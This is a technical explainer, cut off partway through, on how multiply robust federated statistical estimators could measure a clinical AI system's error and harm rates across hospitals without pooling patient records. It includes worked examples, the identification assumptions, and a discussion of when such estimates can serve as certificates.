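# Measuring an AI system's harm rate across hospitals without pooling patient records: what multiply robust federated estimators can certify

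## The problem of measuring one AI system at many hospitals

A federated estimator is a statistical method for calculating one number from records that several institutions hold but do not share. Each institution runs part of the calculation on its own data and sends out only summaries, such as counts and averages, which a coordinator combines. Biostatisticians developed most of these methods to learn how well a drug or an operation works across many hospitals. Some of the methods are also "multiply robust", which means, roughly, that they can still give accurate results when some of the modelling choices are wrong.

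The same methods could also measure an AI system's performance across hospitals. Many hospitals now run the same AI product, such as a model that flags patients at risk of sepsis or one that reads chest X-rays. Hospital boards, vendors and regulators would all like to know how often it goes wrong, which could mean its error rate or its harm rate. The error rate is the share of cases in which the system's output is wrong by a stated standard, such as the verdict of a panel of radiologists. The harm rate is the share of cases with a defined injury. If the model misses a fracture and a doctor catches it an hour later, that is an error but probably not a harm. The harm rate can count injuries that follow the system's output or injuries that its use caused. These two counts can differ widely, because some of the injured patients would have come to the same harm without any AI.

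### Why one hospital is too small

Suppose a hospital reviews 300 cases and finds no harm. The best single estimate of its harm rate is zero, but that estimate is unreliable because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still produce no harm in 300 cases about 74% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple approximation: after n cases without an event, where n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. So 300 cases without harm support a claim that the rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without harm, and if one of the 3,000 involves an injury, the limit rises to about 1.6 in 1,000.

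The 3 comes from finding the harm rate at which a run of cases with no harm would occur only 5% of the time. For 300 cases, the exact rate is 0.99%. A University of York teaching note uses a stricter cut-off of 2.5%, which suits a two-sided interval and gives 1.2%. According to the note, the usual standard-error formula is useless when the count is zero. This matters a good deal when harm is rare.

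Surgeons had the same problem with death rates. In *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated how many operations a hospital must perform to detect a doubled death rate. Coronary bypass surgery required 219, and 90% of the hospitals that did the operation performed that many over three years. Hip replacement, where deaths are much rarer, required 2,668, and fewer than 1% of hospitals performed that many. Of the seven operations in the study, bypass was the only one that most hospitals performed often enough.

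Few people have measured harm from clinical AI, so it is hard to say whether it is more like the bypass case or the hip case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that direct evidence on monitoring such systems in live use comes from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology.

Hospitals have ways to monitor problems together, but the common ones do not yield a harm rate. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its problem-reporting network to AI failures (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports can reveal a kind of failure that a single hospital would see only once in several years. But they lack a denominator, because nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong.

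Automated monitoring can count the cases an AI system handles, but it usually lacks judgments of whether each output was correct. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated such monitoring for two chest X-ray products at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service. Their platform tracked the input images, the AI's findings and how often human readers accepted its output. At one trust, acceptance rose over three months, which they took as a hint that readers were starting to defer to the AI. Acceptance can evidently rise while the error rate stays the same. To measure the error rate, someone has to check individual outputs against an independent standard. This is expensive enough that each reviewed case is worth using more than once.

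### Why the records stay where they are

Hospitals often can't solve this problem by putting all their records in one database. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: the host pays for all the storage and computing, the participants can spend a long time negotiating agreements, and one database is a single point of failure for security. Privacy law also limits pooling. The cases themselves are spread across the country. The United States had over 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, and California, the state with the most, had about 10% of them.

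Under a federated scheme, hospitals send summaries instead of patient records. *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data* (Xiong, Koenecke and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each hospital computes statistics from its own records and a coordinator merges them into an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. In *Efficient collaborative learning of the average treatment effect* (Li and Duan, 2024), the analyst has individual records for one population of interest and only summary statistics from everywhere else. This arrangement suits the AI problem well and does not require many rounds of communication.

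A site is a hospital or other institution that keeps its own records and shares only summaries of them. The target population is the group of patients for whom someone wants to know the AI system's error or harm rate. A source site is a site whose data help estimate a rate for a target population other than its own.

Hospitals don't need to train a model together to measure an AI system's harm rate. Joint training, called federated learning, gets most of the attention. *Federated learning frameworks*, a 2026 paper on software for biomedical research, distinguishes it from federated analysis, in which sites run an analysis locally and someone combines the results. Measuring an existing AI system is federated analysis. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) argues that this may be more valuable than federated learning, because testing a model on each hospital's own data and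 reporting the differences is cheaper and quicker than joint training and directly addresses the problem of models that fail in new places.

Rare events are also less of a problem for counting than for training. Ellrott and colleagues warn that when each site has seen an event only once or twice, federated training cannot combine those cases into a set large enough to learn from. Counts can be added across sites, so two injuries at each of ten hospitals make twenty. But multiply robust federated estimators also require sites to model which patients get injured, which is difficult when a site has only two injuries.

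### Two hospitals and one model

If ten hospitals each review 300 cases and find no harm, their combined cases give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the harm rate for all their patients taken together. That limit may not hold for any one of the ten hospitals, or for an eleventh, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model, and at both it errs on 2% of patients under 65 and 8% of older patients. The hospitals differ only in the age of their patients.

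| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients under 65 | 80% | 30% |
| Share of patients 65 and over | 20% | 70% |
| Error rate, under 65 | 2% | 2% |
| Error rate, 65 and over | 8% | 8% |
| Overall error rate | 3.2% | 6.2% |

If A has reviewed its cases and B has not, B's patients are the target population and A is the source site. Using A's 3.2% for B understates B's rate by 3 points, or nearly half. With equal numbers of patients, averaging the two hospitals' rates gives 4.7%, which is wrong for both.

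The correction uses age as a covariate, meaning a recorded feature of a case that helps make sites comparable. Younger patients make up 30% of B and 80% of A, so each younger patient at A should count as 30/80, or 0.375, of a patient. Older patients make up 70% of B and 20% of A, so each older patient at A should count as 70/20, or 3.5, patients. If A reviewed 1,000 cases, it found 16 errors among 800 younger patients and 16 among 200 older ones. After weighting, the errors in younger patients count as 6 and those in older patients as 56. The total is 62 per 1,000, which matches B's true rate of 6.2%.

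This requires exchanging only two numbers. B tells A that 30% of B's patients are under 65, and A does the weighting on its own computers and sends back the result.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Of those 62 weighted errors, 56 come from 16 older patients at a hospital that sees few of them, so one more error in that group would raise B's estimate by 0.35 percentage points. If we counted harms instead of errors, there might be only one such patient, or none.

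The example also assumes, though A's records cannot confirm it, that the model errs equally often on patients of the same age at both hospitals, an instance of exchangeability across sites. Suppose instead that B has older scanners and the model errs on 12% of B's older patients. B's true rate is then 9.0%, but the calculation from A's records still gives 6.2%. Only reviewed cases from B would reveal the difference, however many cases A reviewed. The method also needs overlap between the hospitals' patients. If A treated nobody over 65, no weighting of its younger patients could estimate the error rate among B's older ones.

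### Two routes to the same number

The alternative to reweighting A's data is to estimate B's error rate with an outcome model, which predicts the outcome (here, an error by the AI) from the covariates. A fits the model, and B applies it to its own mix of patients. At B, 30% of patients have a 2% risk and 70% have an 8% risk, which again gives an error rate of 6.2%.

With two age groups, the routes always give the same answer. But real patients differ in dozens of recorded ways, so analysts have to model both the risks and the weights, and either model can be wrong. Statisticians call the risks and weights nuisance functions, meaning that they have to be estimated to get the answer but are not themselves of interest.

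A doubly robust estimator combines both routes. It starts with the outcome model's prediction for B and corrects it by adding the weighted average of the model's errors at A. If the outcome model is bad, ignoring age and giving every patient a risk of 3.2%, its prediction for B is 3.2%. At A, the model is 1.2 points too high for younger patients and 4.8 points too low for older ones. Weighted to B's mix, its predictions are 3.0 points too low on average, and adding that back gives 6.2%. If instead the outcome model is right but the weights are bad, with every patient counting for 1, the errors average zero in each age group, so the weighting makes no difference and the estimate is again 6.2%. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 3.2%, the same as with no adjustment.

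*A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that doubly robust methods are biased when both models are wrong, and that they remain sensitive to poor overlap because they still use weights. Double robustness also doesn't correct for B's older scanners, since both routes assume that patients of the same age fare alike at both hospitals.

*Multiply Robust Federated Estimation of Targeted Average Treatment Effects* (Han, Shen and Zubizarreta, 2023) extends this idea by letting each site propose several candidate models based on its local knowledge and covariates. The method then blends the models according to how well they predict held-out cases. Within a site, one correct candidate is enough (a parallel either-or condition covers the differences between sites). Having several candidates improves the odds that one is correct but does not guarantee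 it, and with many covariates it would be a little surprising if one were exactly correct.

### Estimates and certificates

The rates in the example so far are estimates, or best guesses. A certificate here means an upper bound on a rate that holds with a stated probability under listed assumptions. For the hospital with 300 clean cases, the estimate is zero. The certificate would be that the harm rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence, provided that the cases are independent, that they represent the patients in question and that the reviewers missed no harm. Someone deciding whether to keep the system running mostly wants the certificate, including its conditions.

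It helps to judge each of these methods on three separate questions: whether its estimate is right on average, whether its bound holds as often as claimed, and what someone could learn about patients from the shared numbers.

Robustness to wrong models helps keep the estimate right on average, but it does not ensure that the bound around the estimate is reliable. An estimate can be right on average while its "95%" bound holds only 85% of the time, and such a bound cannot certify a harm rate at the 95% level. The interval that Han and colleagues attach to their estimate relies on a large-sample approximation, which may not be justified when there are only a handful of injuries. Guo and colleagues add that several methods use the data to choose which sites to trust, and that the reported intervals do not always reflect the uncertainty this step introduces.

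Ellrott and colleagues write that federated learning moves the privacy risk without eliminating it, and that summary statistics can leak individual counts. A small hospital that reports one injury among its patients over age 90 has nearly identified that patient. Protecting patients can weaken the bound, since adding random noise to the statistics also makes the rate less certain.

Han and colleagues built the main estimator for average treatment effects, meaning the difference between the average outcome if everyone in the target population received a treatment and the average outcome if nobody did. Part of their motivation also applies to measuring an AI system's harm rate, because they cite rare outcomes and underrepresented patients as reasons to combine sites. Their set-up also allows yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an error or injury occurred. But their simulations use a continuous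 outcome, the survey by Guo and colleagues lists the method for continuous outcomes only, and their paper does not discuss auditing AI systems. Using the estimator for such an audit is therefore an extrapolation, and the extrapolation is weakest for rare yes-or-no harms.

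## How one hospital's records can speak for another's patients

Han and colleagues write the average treatment effect in the target population as

$$\Delta_T=\mu_{1,T}-\mu_{0,T},\qquad \mu_{a,T}=E\{Y(a)\mid R=T\},$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome with the treatment ($a=1$) or without it ($a=0$), $R$ is the patient's site and $T$ is the target site. The records show only one of each patient's two possible outcomes. The method estimates the two averages, $\mu_{1,T}$ and $\mu_{0,T}$, separately and subtracts.

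An AI system's error rate is a single average, which makes the problem simpler. Suppose hospital A's staff check only some of the AI's outputs against an independent standard, and let "treatment" mean that someone checked the case. Then $\mu_{1,T}$ is the error rate staff would find if they checked every case in the target population. This is a missing-data problem. *Demystifying a class of multiply robust estimators* (Li, Gu and Liu, 2020) studied it, and Han and colleagues took the technique they use for blending candidate models from that paper.

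### Seven assumptions

Let $X$ stand for all the covariates that a source site records, and $V$ for the ones that the target site records too.

| | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A patient's recorded outcome is the one that goes with the treatment received, and other patients' treatment doesn't affect it | An alert about one patient pulls a nurse away from another |
| A2 | At the target site, treated and untreated patients with the same $V$ have the same expected $Y(a)$ | Doctors treat patients who look sicker, and $V$ doesn't capture how they look |
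| A3 | At the target site, every kind of patient has some chance of treatment and some chance of none | Nobody over 80 gets the operation |
| A4 | At a source site, treated and untreated patients with the same $X$ have the same expected $Y(a)$ | Staff check outputs that look odd, and $X$ leaves out what looked odd |
| A5 | At a source site, every kind of patient has some chance of treatment and some chance of none | Staff never check night-time scans |
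| A6 | Patients with the same $V$ have the same expected $Y(a)$ at every site | B has older scanners |
| A7 | Every kind of patient, as described by $V$, has some chance of being at the source site | A treats nobody over 65 |

A1 to A3 let the target site calculate its average from its own records. A1 and A4 to A7 let a source site calculate the target's average, even if the target site has checked no cases.

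Each site can count how many patients of each kind it treated, so its records can reveal failures of A3, A5 and A7. According to Han and colleagues, no data can test A2 or A6, and A4 is the same kind of assumption as A2. They add that A2, A4 and A6 hold automatically if $V$ contains every covariate that modifies the treatment's effect, including those that differ between sites. This seems too strong if "modifies the treatment's effect" has its usual meaning, because a covariate that influences both who gets treated and how patients fare would bias the comparison if $V$ omitted it, even if it didn't change the treatment's effect.

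An audit has an advantage here over a treatment study because a hospital can randomly choose which cases to check. This makes A4 and A5 hold by design and doesn't alter anyone's care.

A lottery within a hospital cannot guarantee A6, the exchangeability across sites from the scanner example. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (2025) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of this requirement. The weaker one is that the treatment has the same effect on similar patients at both sites. The stronger one, which is A6, is that similar patients have the same expected outcomes at both sites. Suppose injuries affect 1% of A's patients without the AI and 2% with it, compared with 3% and 4% of B's. The effect is one percentage point at both hospitals, so the weaker condition holds and the stronger one fails. The weaker condition is in principle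 enough to estimate the harm that the AI's use *caused*, because that harm is the difference between injury rates with and without the AI. It isn't enough to estimate an error rate or a count of all injuries that follow the AI's output.

Han and colleagues suggest asking how much the answer would change if A6 failed by a limited amount. If expected outcomes for similar patients differ between the sites by at most $\delta$, the target's true average lies within $\delta$ of what the source's records imply. In the earlier example, A's records gave 6.2% for B, but B's true rate with its older scanners was 9.0%. Allowing for a difference of up to 4 points would have given a range of 2.2% to 10.2%, which includes the true rate, but choosing 4 points would have required some outside reason.

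### The target site's own estimate

For the target site Han and colleagues use a standard doubly robust estimator, augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW):

$$\hat\mu_T=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in T}\left[\hat m_T(V_i)+\frac{D_i}{\hat\pi_T(V_i)}\{Y_i-\hat m_T(V_i)\}\right].$$

Here $D_i$ is 1 if staff checked case $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat m_T$ is the outcome model, and $\hat\pi_T$ is the propensity score, which in this setting is the probability that staff check a case with those covariates. Hats mark estimates.

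In this example, hospital A is its own target. It has 1,000 patients, 800 of them under 65. Staff check a quarter of the younger patients' cases and find 4 errors in 200. They check half of the older patients' cases and find 8 errors in 100. The raw rate is 12 in 300, or 4%, which is too high because staff checked a larger share of the older patients' cases, where errors are more common. Weighting corrects this by counting each checked younger case as four patients and each checked older case as two, which gives 16 + 16 = 32 errors per 1,000 patients, or 3.2%.

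AIPW arrives at 3.2% even with a poor outcome model. Suppose the model predicts a 4% risk for everyone, so the estimate starts at 4%. Among the checked younger patients, the model predicts 8 errors and staff found 4. Among the older ones, it predicts 4 and staff found 8. Weighting the differences, −4 and +4, by four and two gives −16 + 8 = −8 errors per 1,000 patients, which lowers the estimate by 0.8 points to 3.2%.

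### Borrowing another hospital's cases

The estimator for a source site $k$ has three parts:

$$\hat\mu_k=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in T}\hat\tau_k(V_i)}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\hat\zeta_k(V_i)\{\hat m_k(X_i)-\hat\tau_k(V_i)\}}_{\text{summary correction}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\frac{D_i\,\hat\zeta_k(V_i)}{\hat\pi_k(X_i)}\{Y_i-\hat m_k(X_i)\}}_{\text{outcome correction}}.$$

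The estimator has four nuisance functions. The propensity score $\hat\pi_k$ and the outcome model $\hat m_k$ describe the source site and use all the covariates it records. The density ratio $\hat\zeta_k$ weights the source's patients to resemble the target's. The function $\hat\tau_k$ is a second regression, of the outcome model's predictions on the covariates that both sites record.

The prediction applies this second regression to the target's patients. The summary correction makes up for anything the second regression lost in restating the outcome model. The outcome correction compares the outcome model's predictions with the errors staff found, using one weight for which cases staff checked and another for the difference between the hospitals.

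With B as the target and A's 300 checked cases as the source, the weights for the two hospitals' age mix are 0.375 and 3.5, as before. A checked younger case counts for 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 and a checked older case for 2 × 3.5 = 7. Suppose the outcome model again predicts 4% for everyone. The second regression then does too, so the prediction for B is 4% and the summary correction is zero. The outcome correction is (−4 × 1.5) + (4 × 7) = 22 per 1,000, or 2.2 points, which brings the total to B's true rate of 6.2%.

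The summary correction matters when the outcome model is right and the second regression isn't. Suppose the outcome model gives the true risks of 2% and 8%, but the second regression ignores age and gives everyone A's average of 3.2%, so the prediction for B is also 3.2%. The summary correction adds 0.3 × (2 − 3.2) + 0.7 × (8 − 3.2) = 3.0 points, the outcome correction is zero, and the answer is again 6.2%.

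### Finding the weights from one number

An analyst could get the density ratio by modelling which hospital each patient came from, but only if all the records were in one place. Suppose each hospital has 1,000 patients, with 700 older patients at B and 200 at A. An older patient's odds of being at B are then 3.5. The other 300 patients at B and 800 at A are younger, so a younger patient's odds are 0.375. Han and colleagues show that weighting by such odds is equivalent to weighting by the density ratio, up to a constant.

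They avoid pooling by assuming that the density ratio is an "exponential tilt", meaning that it has the form

$$\zeta_k(V)=\exp\{-\theta^{\top}\psi(V)\},$$

where $\psi(V)$ is a chosen list of features that begins with the constant 1. The source site picks the $\theta$ at which its own weighted averages match the target's plain averages:

$$\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i\in T}\psi(V_i)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}\psi(V_i)\exp\{-\theta^{\top}\psi(V_i)\}.$$

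The target has to send only the left-hand side. This way of fitting the tilt across sites comes from an earlier method in *Federated Adaptive Causal Estimation (FACE) of Target Treatment Effects* (Han, Hou and colleagues, 2023).

In the two-hospital example the features are the constant and an indicator for being 65 or over, and B sends the number 0.7. Write $w_y$ and $w_o$ for the weights on younger and older patients. A knows that its own shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so it solves

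$$0.8\,w_y+0.2\,w_o=1,\qquad 0.2\,w_o=0.7.$$

The second equation gives $w_o=3.5$, and then $w_y=(1-0.7)/0.8=0.375$. In the tilt's own terms, $\theta$ is 0.98 for the constant and −2.23 for being older.

The tilt's form can be wrong when a covariate is continuous, unlike with a single yes-or-no covariate, where the tilt has as many unknowns as there are groups. Say the patients at two other hospitals are all 40, 60 or 80 years old. The shares at the source are 20%, 60% and 20%, and at the target they are 40%, 20% and 40%. The average age is 60 at both, so if the target sends only its average age, the source gives every patient a weight of 1. If the AI errs on 2% of the 40- and 60-year-olds and 8% of the 80-year-olds, the weighted estimate is 3.2%, while the target's true rate is 4.4%. Sending the average of age squared as well would fix this case. The FACE paper notes that such extra terms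 can capture differences in spread and skew, but they require sharing more information. Even then, matching the average of each covariate does not guarantee a match on how covariates occur together, such as the share of patients who are both old and diabetic.

Beclin and Vo (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Causal Meta-Mediation Analysis with Survival Outcomes*, criticise another federated estimator for relying on an exponential tilt, which makes it vulnerable if that form is wrong. They instead use federated learning to model which site each patient belongs to, with the sites exchanging model updates over repeated rounds. This allows more flexible models, but the algorithm they print is a multinomial regression, and the odds in an ordinary multinomial regression have the same exponential form as the tilt. Their approach is therefore more flexible only if the sites fit a richer model.

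Large differences between hospitals also cause a practical problem, because a few patients get enormous weights. Han and colleagues trimmed every density ratio in their simulations to between 0.01 and 100. Even with trimming, if a source site has 1,000 patients and the weights average 1, a single patient with a weight of 100 has a tenth of the total weight.

### When the target hospital records less

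Hospitals often record different covariates, and the second regression addresses this covariate mismatch. Suppose the AI errs more often on patients with metal implants, which A records but B doesn't. Among A's 200 older patients, 80 have implants and the AI errs on 14% of them. It errs on 4% of the other 120, so the overall rate for A's older patients is still 8%.

Suppose also that A's staff prefer to check patients with implants, and check 60 of the 80 who have them but only 40 of the 120 who don't. They would expect to find about 10 errors in these 100 cases. An analyst who used only age, because B records nothing else, would conclude that the AI errs on 10% of older patients. The estimate for B would then be 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%, which is too high.

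Han and colleagues instead have A fit an outcome model with both age and implants, which gives 14% and 4% for older patients. A then predicts the risk for all 200 older patients, including those whose cases nobody checked, and regresses these predictions on age alone. This gives 8% for older patients, and B's estimate is then 6.2%. If the second regression is linear, A can apply it to B's covariate averages. For other kinds of regression, A would have to send the fitted model to B.

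This correction for covariate mismatch removes only the bias from how A chose its cases. It doesn't estimate how many of B's patients have implants, so it works only if implants are as common among older patients at B as at A. If 70% of B's older patients have them, the AI errs on 11% of that group and B's true rate is 8.3%, but the method still gives 6.2%. A6 rules this case out because it requires similar outcomes for patients who match on the *shared* covariates. B should therefore record any feature that affects the AI's accuracy and might be more common there, even if only as a rough count.

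### Mixing candidate models

Only the propensity score and the outcome model can have several candidates. The density ratio and the second regression get one model each.

To blend the propensity candidates, a site splits its records at random into two parts, fits every candidate on one part and scores them on the other. The candidates start with equal weights, and the site updates these weights as it goes through the held-out cases in order. Before each case, a candidate's weight is proportional to the probability it assigned to what was observed in the earlier held-out cases. Its final weight is the average of these running weights over the held-out cases. The site blends candidates for a yes-or-no outcome the same way, using only the checked cases. For continuous outcomes, it replaces the probabilities with a score based on squared prediction errors.

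Suppose A has two candidate outcome models. One uses age and correctly predicts a risk of 2% for younger patients and 8% for older ones. The other is flat, predicting 4% for everyone. The held-out half of the checked cases contains 100 younger patients with 2 errors and 50 older patients with 4. These results are about 4.3 times as probable under the age model as under the flat one, so the age model's running weight ends at 81%. Its final weight is the average of the running weight over the whole sequence, so it is lower, about 67% if the errors are spread evenly. The final weight would be 95% with ten times as many cases and over 99% with a hundred times as many.

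This is why one correct candidate is enough. As data accumulate the blend approaches the correct model, and the doubly robust formula needs only one of its two ingredients to be right. Li and colleagues prove the general version. They also show that several earlier "multiply robust" estimators were doubly robust estimators all along, with the candidates combined into one final propensity score and one final outcome model. Extra candidates therefore give each ingredient more chances to be right, and the number of ingredients stays the same. (Other estimators go by the same name and work differently. One of them needs two of three models to be right.)

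Rare outcomes slow this down a lot. If both of A's candidates predicted injuries at a tenth of the error rates above, the 150 held-out cases would contain fewer than one injury on average. The correct model's weight would typically end up around 52%, so the site would hardly have learned which model was better.

The theory is also weak for rare outcomes. For the blended propensity score, Li and colleagues bound the average squared error by

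$$\min_j \frac{2}{c_j^2}\,E\|\hat\pi_j-\pi\|^2+\frac{2\log J}{n_{\text{held out}}},$$

where $J$ is the number of candidates and $c_j$ is a floor such that candidate $j$'s predictions stay between $c_j$ and $1-c_j$. For checking probabilities of 25% to 50%, the factor $2/c_j^2$ is 32. For predicted injury risks as low as 0.2%, it is 500,000. The last term is a problem as well. With two candidates and 150 held-out cases it allows a typical error of nearly 10 percentage points, more than any of the error rates in the age example. Blending may do far better in practice than this bound, but the bound offers a small audit of rare harm almost no assurance.

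### Two either-or conditions

The main result for a single site is Theorem 2 of Han and colleagues. It has two pairs of conditions:

- **B1:** one of the candidate propensity models is right.
- **B2:** one of the candidate outcome models is right.
- **C1:** the density ratio model is right.
- **C2:** the second regression is right.

Under A1 to A7 and some technical conditions such as bounded weights, the source site's estimate converges to the target's true average if at least one of B1 and B2 holds *and* at least one of C1 and C2 holds. According to an appendix to the paper, only one of the candidate models has to be correct, but this leaves out the requirement on C1 and C2.

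One of the four combinations this allows is hard to achieve. In it, the propensity score and the second regression are right, but the outcome model and the density ratio are wrong. The second regression is fitted to the outcome model's predictions, so it normally inherits their mistakes. If A's outcome model predicts 4% for everyone, the second regression does too. Suppose A also gives every patient a density ratio of 1. The estimate for B is then 4% minus 0.8 points, or 3.2%, which is A's rate, even though the propensity score is perfect. So if the outcome model is wrong, the density ratio generally has to be right.

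The theorem also bounds the size of the error:

$$|\hat\mu_k-\mu_T|=O_p\!\left(n^{-1/2}+\|\hat\pi_k-\pi_k\|\,\|\hat m_k-m_k\|+\|\hat\zeta_k-\zeta_k\|\,\|\hat\tau_k-\tau_k\|\right).$$

The $n^{-1/2}$ term is ordinary sampling error, which halves when the sample quadruples. Each of the other terms is the product of the errors in two nuisance functions.

The doubly robust estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so when both are small, it is much smaller than either. Suppose the AI errs on 8% of hospital A's older patients and staff check 50% of those patients' cases, but the outcome model estimates 7% and the propensity model estimates 55%. The outcome model alone is off by 1 point. Weighting alone gives 8% × 50/55 = 7.27%, which is off by 0.73 points. The doubly robust estimate is 7% + (50/55) × 1 point = 7.91%, which is off by 0.09 points.

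A confidence interval needs more than convergence. For the usual interval to work, sampling error has to dominate everything else as the sample grows. Multiplying the bound by $\sqrt n$ shows what this takes, since each product must then still shrink to zero:

$$\|\hat\pi_k-\pi_k\|\,\|\hat m_k-m_k\|=o_p(n^{-1/2}),\qquad \|\hat\zeta_k-\zeta_k\|\,\|\hat\tau_k-\tau_k\|=o_p(n^{-1/2}).$$

(The main text of the preprint by Han and colleagues misprints the first condition with $\hat\tau_{a,k}-\pi_{a,k}$, which would subtract a probability of treatment from a predicted outcome. The published version has the right symbol.) Flexible machine-learning models can meet these conditions even though their errors shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$. If both errors in a pair shrink like $n^{-0.3}$, then at 10,000 cases each is about 0.063 and their product is 0.004, compared with 0.01 for $n^{-1/2}$. At a million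 cases the product is 0.00025, compared with 0.001.

One correct model is enough for the estimate to converge, but a certificate also needs the theorem's confidence interval, which requires the rate condition to hold. Suppose the outcome model is wrong and stays wrong however much data arrives. Its error settles at a fixed size, so the product of the two models' errors shrinks only as fast as the propensity score's error. For an ordinary correct regression model, that rate is $n^{-1/2}$, which is too slow to meet the condition. Li and colleagues likewise assume that one candidate of *each* kind is correct when they prove that their estimator follows a normal distribution.

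If the hospital chooses which cases to check by lottery and knows each case's exact probability of being chosen, the propensity error is zero. The first product is then also zero, however bad the outcome model is, but the product for the differences between hospitals remains.

When the rate conditions hold, the estimate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, which is roughly the smallest variance possible without stronger assumptions. That variance can still be large because it depends on the square of the density ratio. In the two-hospital example, the formula gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points for B's rate of 6.2%. Checking about 160 randomly chosen cases at B would give about the same standard error as using A's 300.

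### When every candidate is wrong

If every candidate propensity model and outcome model is wrong, the blended estimate converges to a wrong value. Li and colleagues simulated this with 200 and with 1,000 records. The bias was smaller in the larger sample whenever at least one candidate was right, but showed no such trend when none was. They caution against treating double robustness as a cure-all and recommend learning more about how the data arose.

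More data can mislead someone who relies on the interval, by narrowing it around a wrong estimate. Suppose A checks 100,000 cases, ignores age in every model and gives all patients equal weight. Its estimate for B would be 3.2% with a margin of about 0.1 points, while the true rate is 6.2%. The blending weights would not reveal the error, since they only rank the candidates against each other. A site could detect it by comparing predictions with actual errors within age groups, provided it recorded age and thought to make the comparison.

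### Other federated estimators

The survey by Guo and colleagues lists the method as MR_L1, in a family of doubly robust federated estimators. In the table, "rounds" is the number of times the sites exchange information.

| Method | Distinctive feature | Rounds | Outcomes listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACE | Density-ratio weights, with protection against unsuitable sites | One | Yes-or-no, continuous |
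| MR_L1 | Sites may record different covariates | One | Continuous |
| CLB-AIPW | Sites average their nuisance models before estimating, which helps when their patients don't overlap | One | Continuous |
| ECO-ATE | Reaches the efficiency bound despite limits on data sharing | Two | Continuous |
| PFWS | Also estimates risk ratios, and selects compatible sites | One | Yes-or-no, continuous |
| TFLF | Estimates effects that vary between patients, and excludes unsuitable sites | One | Yes-or-no, continuous |
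| Fed-AIPW | Builds a shared propensity score from the sites' own scores | Repeated | Yes-or-no, continuous |

FACE is the method most similar to MR_L1. It uses the same tilt, but it assumes that all sites record the same covariates and has only one model for each nuisance function. MR_L1 adds the second regression and the candidate models. Both methods then weight each source site by comparing the site's estimate with the target's own.

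Hospitals that run the same AI product may well log the same covariates in the same format, in which case the second regression adds little. FACE or TFLF might then be the more natural starting point. MR_L1 looks most useful when one hospital records something important about its patients that the others don't, or when the hospitals can't agree on a model.

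## Combining hospitals that differ

MR_L1 and FACE both finish by merging the sites' estimates of the target's rate into one number. Suppose hospital B has now checked 160 randomly chosen cases of its own and wants help from two source sites, hospital A, with its 300 checked cases, and a new hospital, C, which has checked 1,000 random cases. C's patients have the same age mix as B's, but its scanners are newer, and the AI errs on only 4% of its older patients. C's records therefore imply an error rate of 3.4% for B (0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 4%), but B's true rate is 6.2%. For now, assume every estimate equals its expected value.

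| Site | Checked cases | Estimate of B's rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (the target) | 160 | 6.2% | 1.9 points |
| A | 300 | 6.2% | 1.9 points |
| C | 1,000 | 3.4% | 0.6 points |

Han and colleagues write the combined estimate as

$$\hat\mu_G=\hat\mu_T+\sum_k\hat\eta_k\,(\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_T),$$

where $\hat\eta_k$ is the weight on site $k$. No weight is negative, and together with the target's own they add up to 1. The formula starts from the target's estimate and moves it part of the way towards each source's.

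### Choosing the weights

The simplest choice is to weight each site by its number of checked cases, which gives C 68% of the weight and a combined estimate of 4.3%. Another common choice is to weight by the inverse of each estimate's variance, which gives the most precise combination if all the sites are estimating the same thing. C then gets 85% of the weight, and the estimate is 3.8%, with a narrow 95% interval of 2.8% to 4.9% that excludes the true rate. This is negative transfer, which Han and colleagues define in the FACE paper as an increase in an estimator's bias or large-sample variance from adding a source.

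Without C, both weightings give the right answer. Inverse-variance weighting splits the weight about evenly between A and B and lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. Sample-size weighting gives A nearly two thirds of the weight, which is too much because A's 300 cases estimate B's harm rate only about as precisely as B's own 160.

Inverse-variance weighting has a further problem when harm is rare. A site's estimated variance depends on the harm rate its staff found, so a site that happens to find few injuries looks more precise and gets more weight. Under the usual formula, a site that finds no injuries has an estimated variance of zero and gets all the weight.

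Han and colleagues instead choose the weights with a penalized regression:

$$\hat\eta=\arg\min_{\eta_k\ge 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat\xi_{T,i}-\sum_k\eta_k\big(\hat\xi_{T,i}-\hat\xi_{k,i}-\hat\delta_k\big)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_k|\eta_k|\,\hat\delta_k^2.$$

The influence functions $\hat\xi_{T,i}$ and $\hat\xi_{k,i}$ give record $i$'s approximate contribution to the error in the target's estimate and in site $k$'s estimate. The disagreement between the two estimates is $\hat\delta_k=\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_T$. Apart from a small term in $\hat\delta_k$, the first sum measures the variance of the combined estimate. The second sum is a penalty that grows with the square of the disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. FACE uses a version written in terms of summary statistics, so no site has to share values for individual records.

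A case with one source, independent of the target, shows what the penalty does. The problem then reduces approximately to minimising

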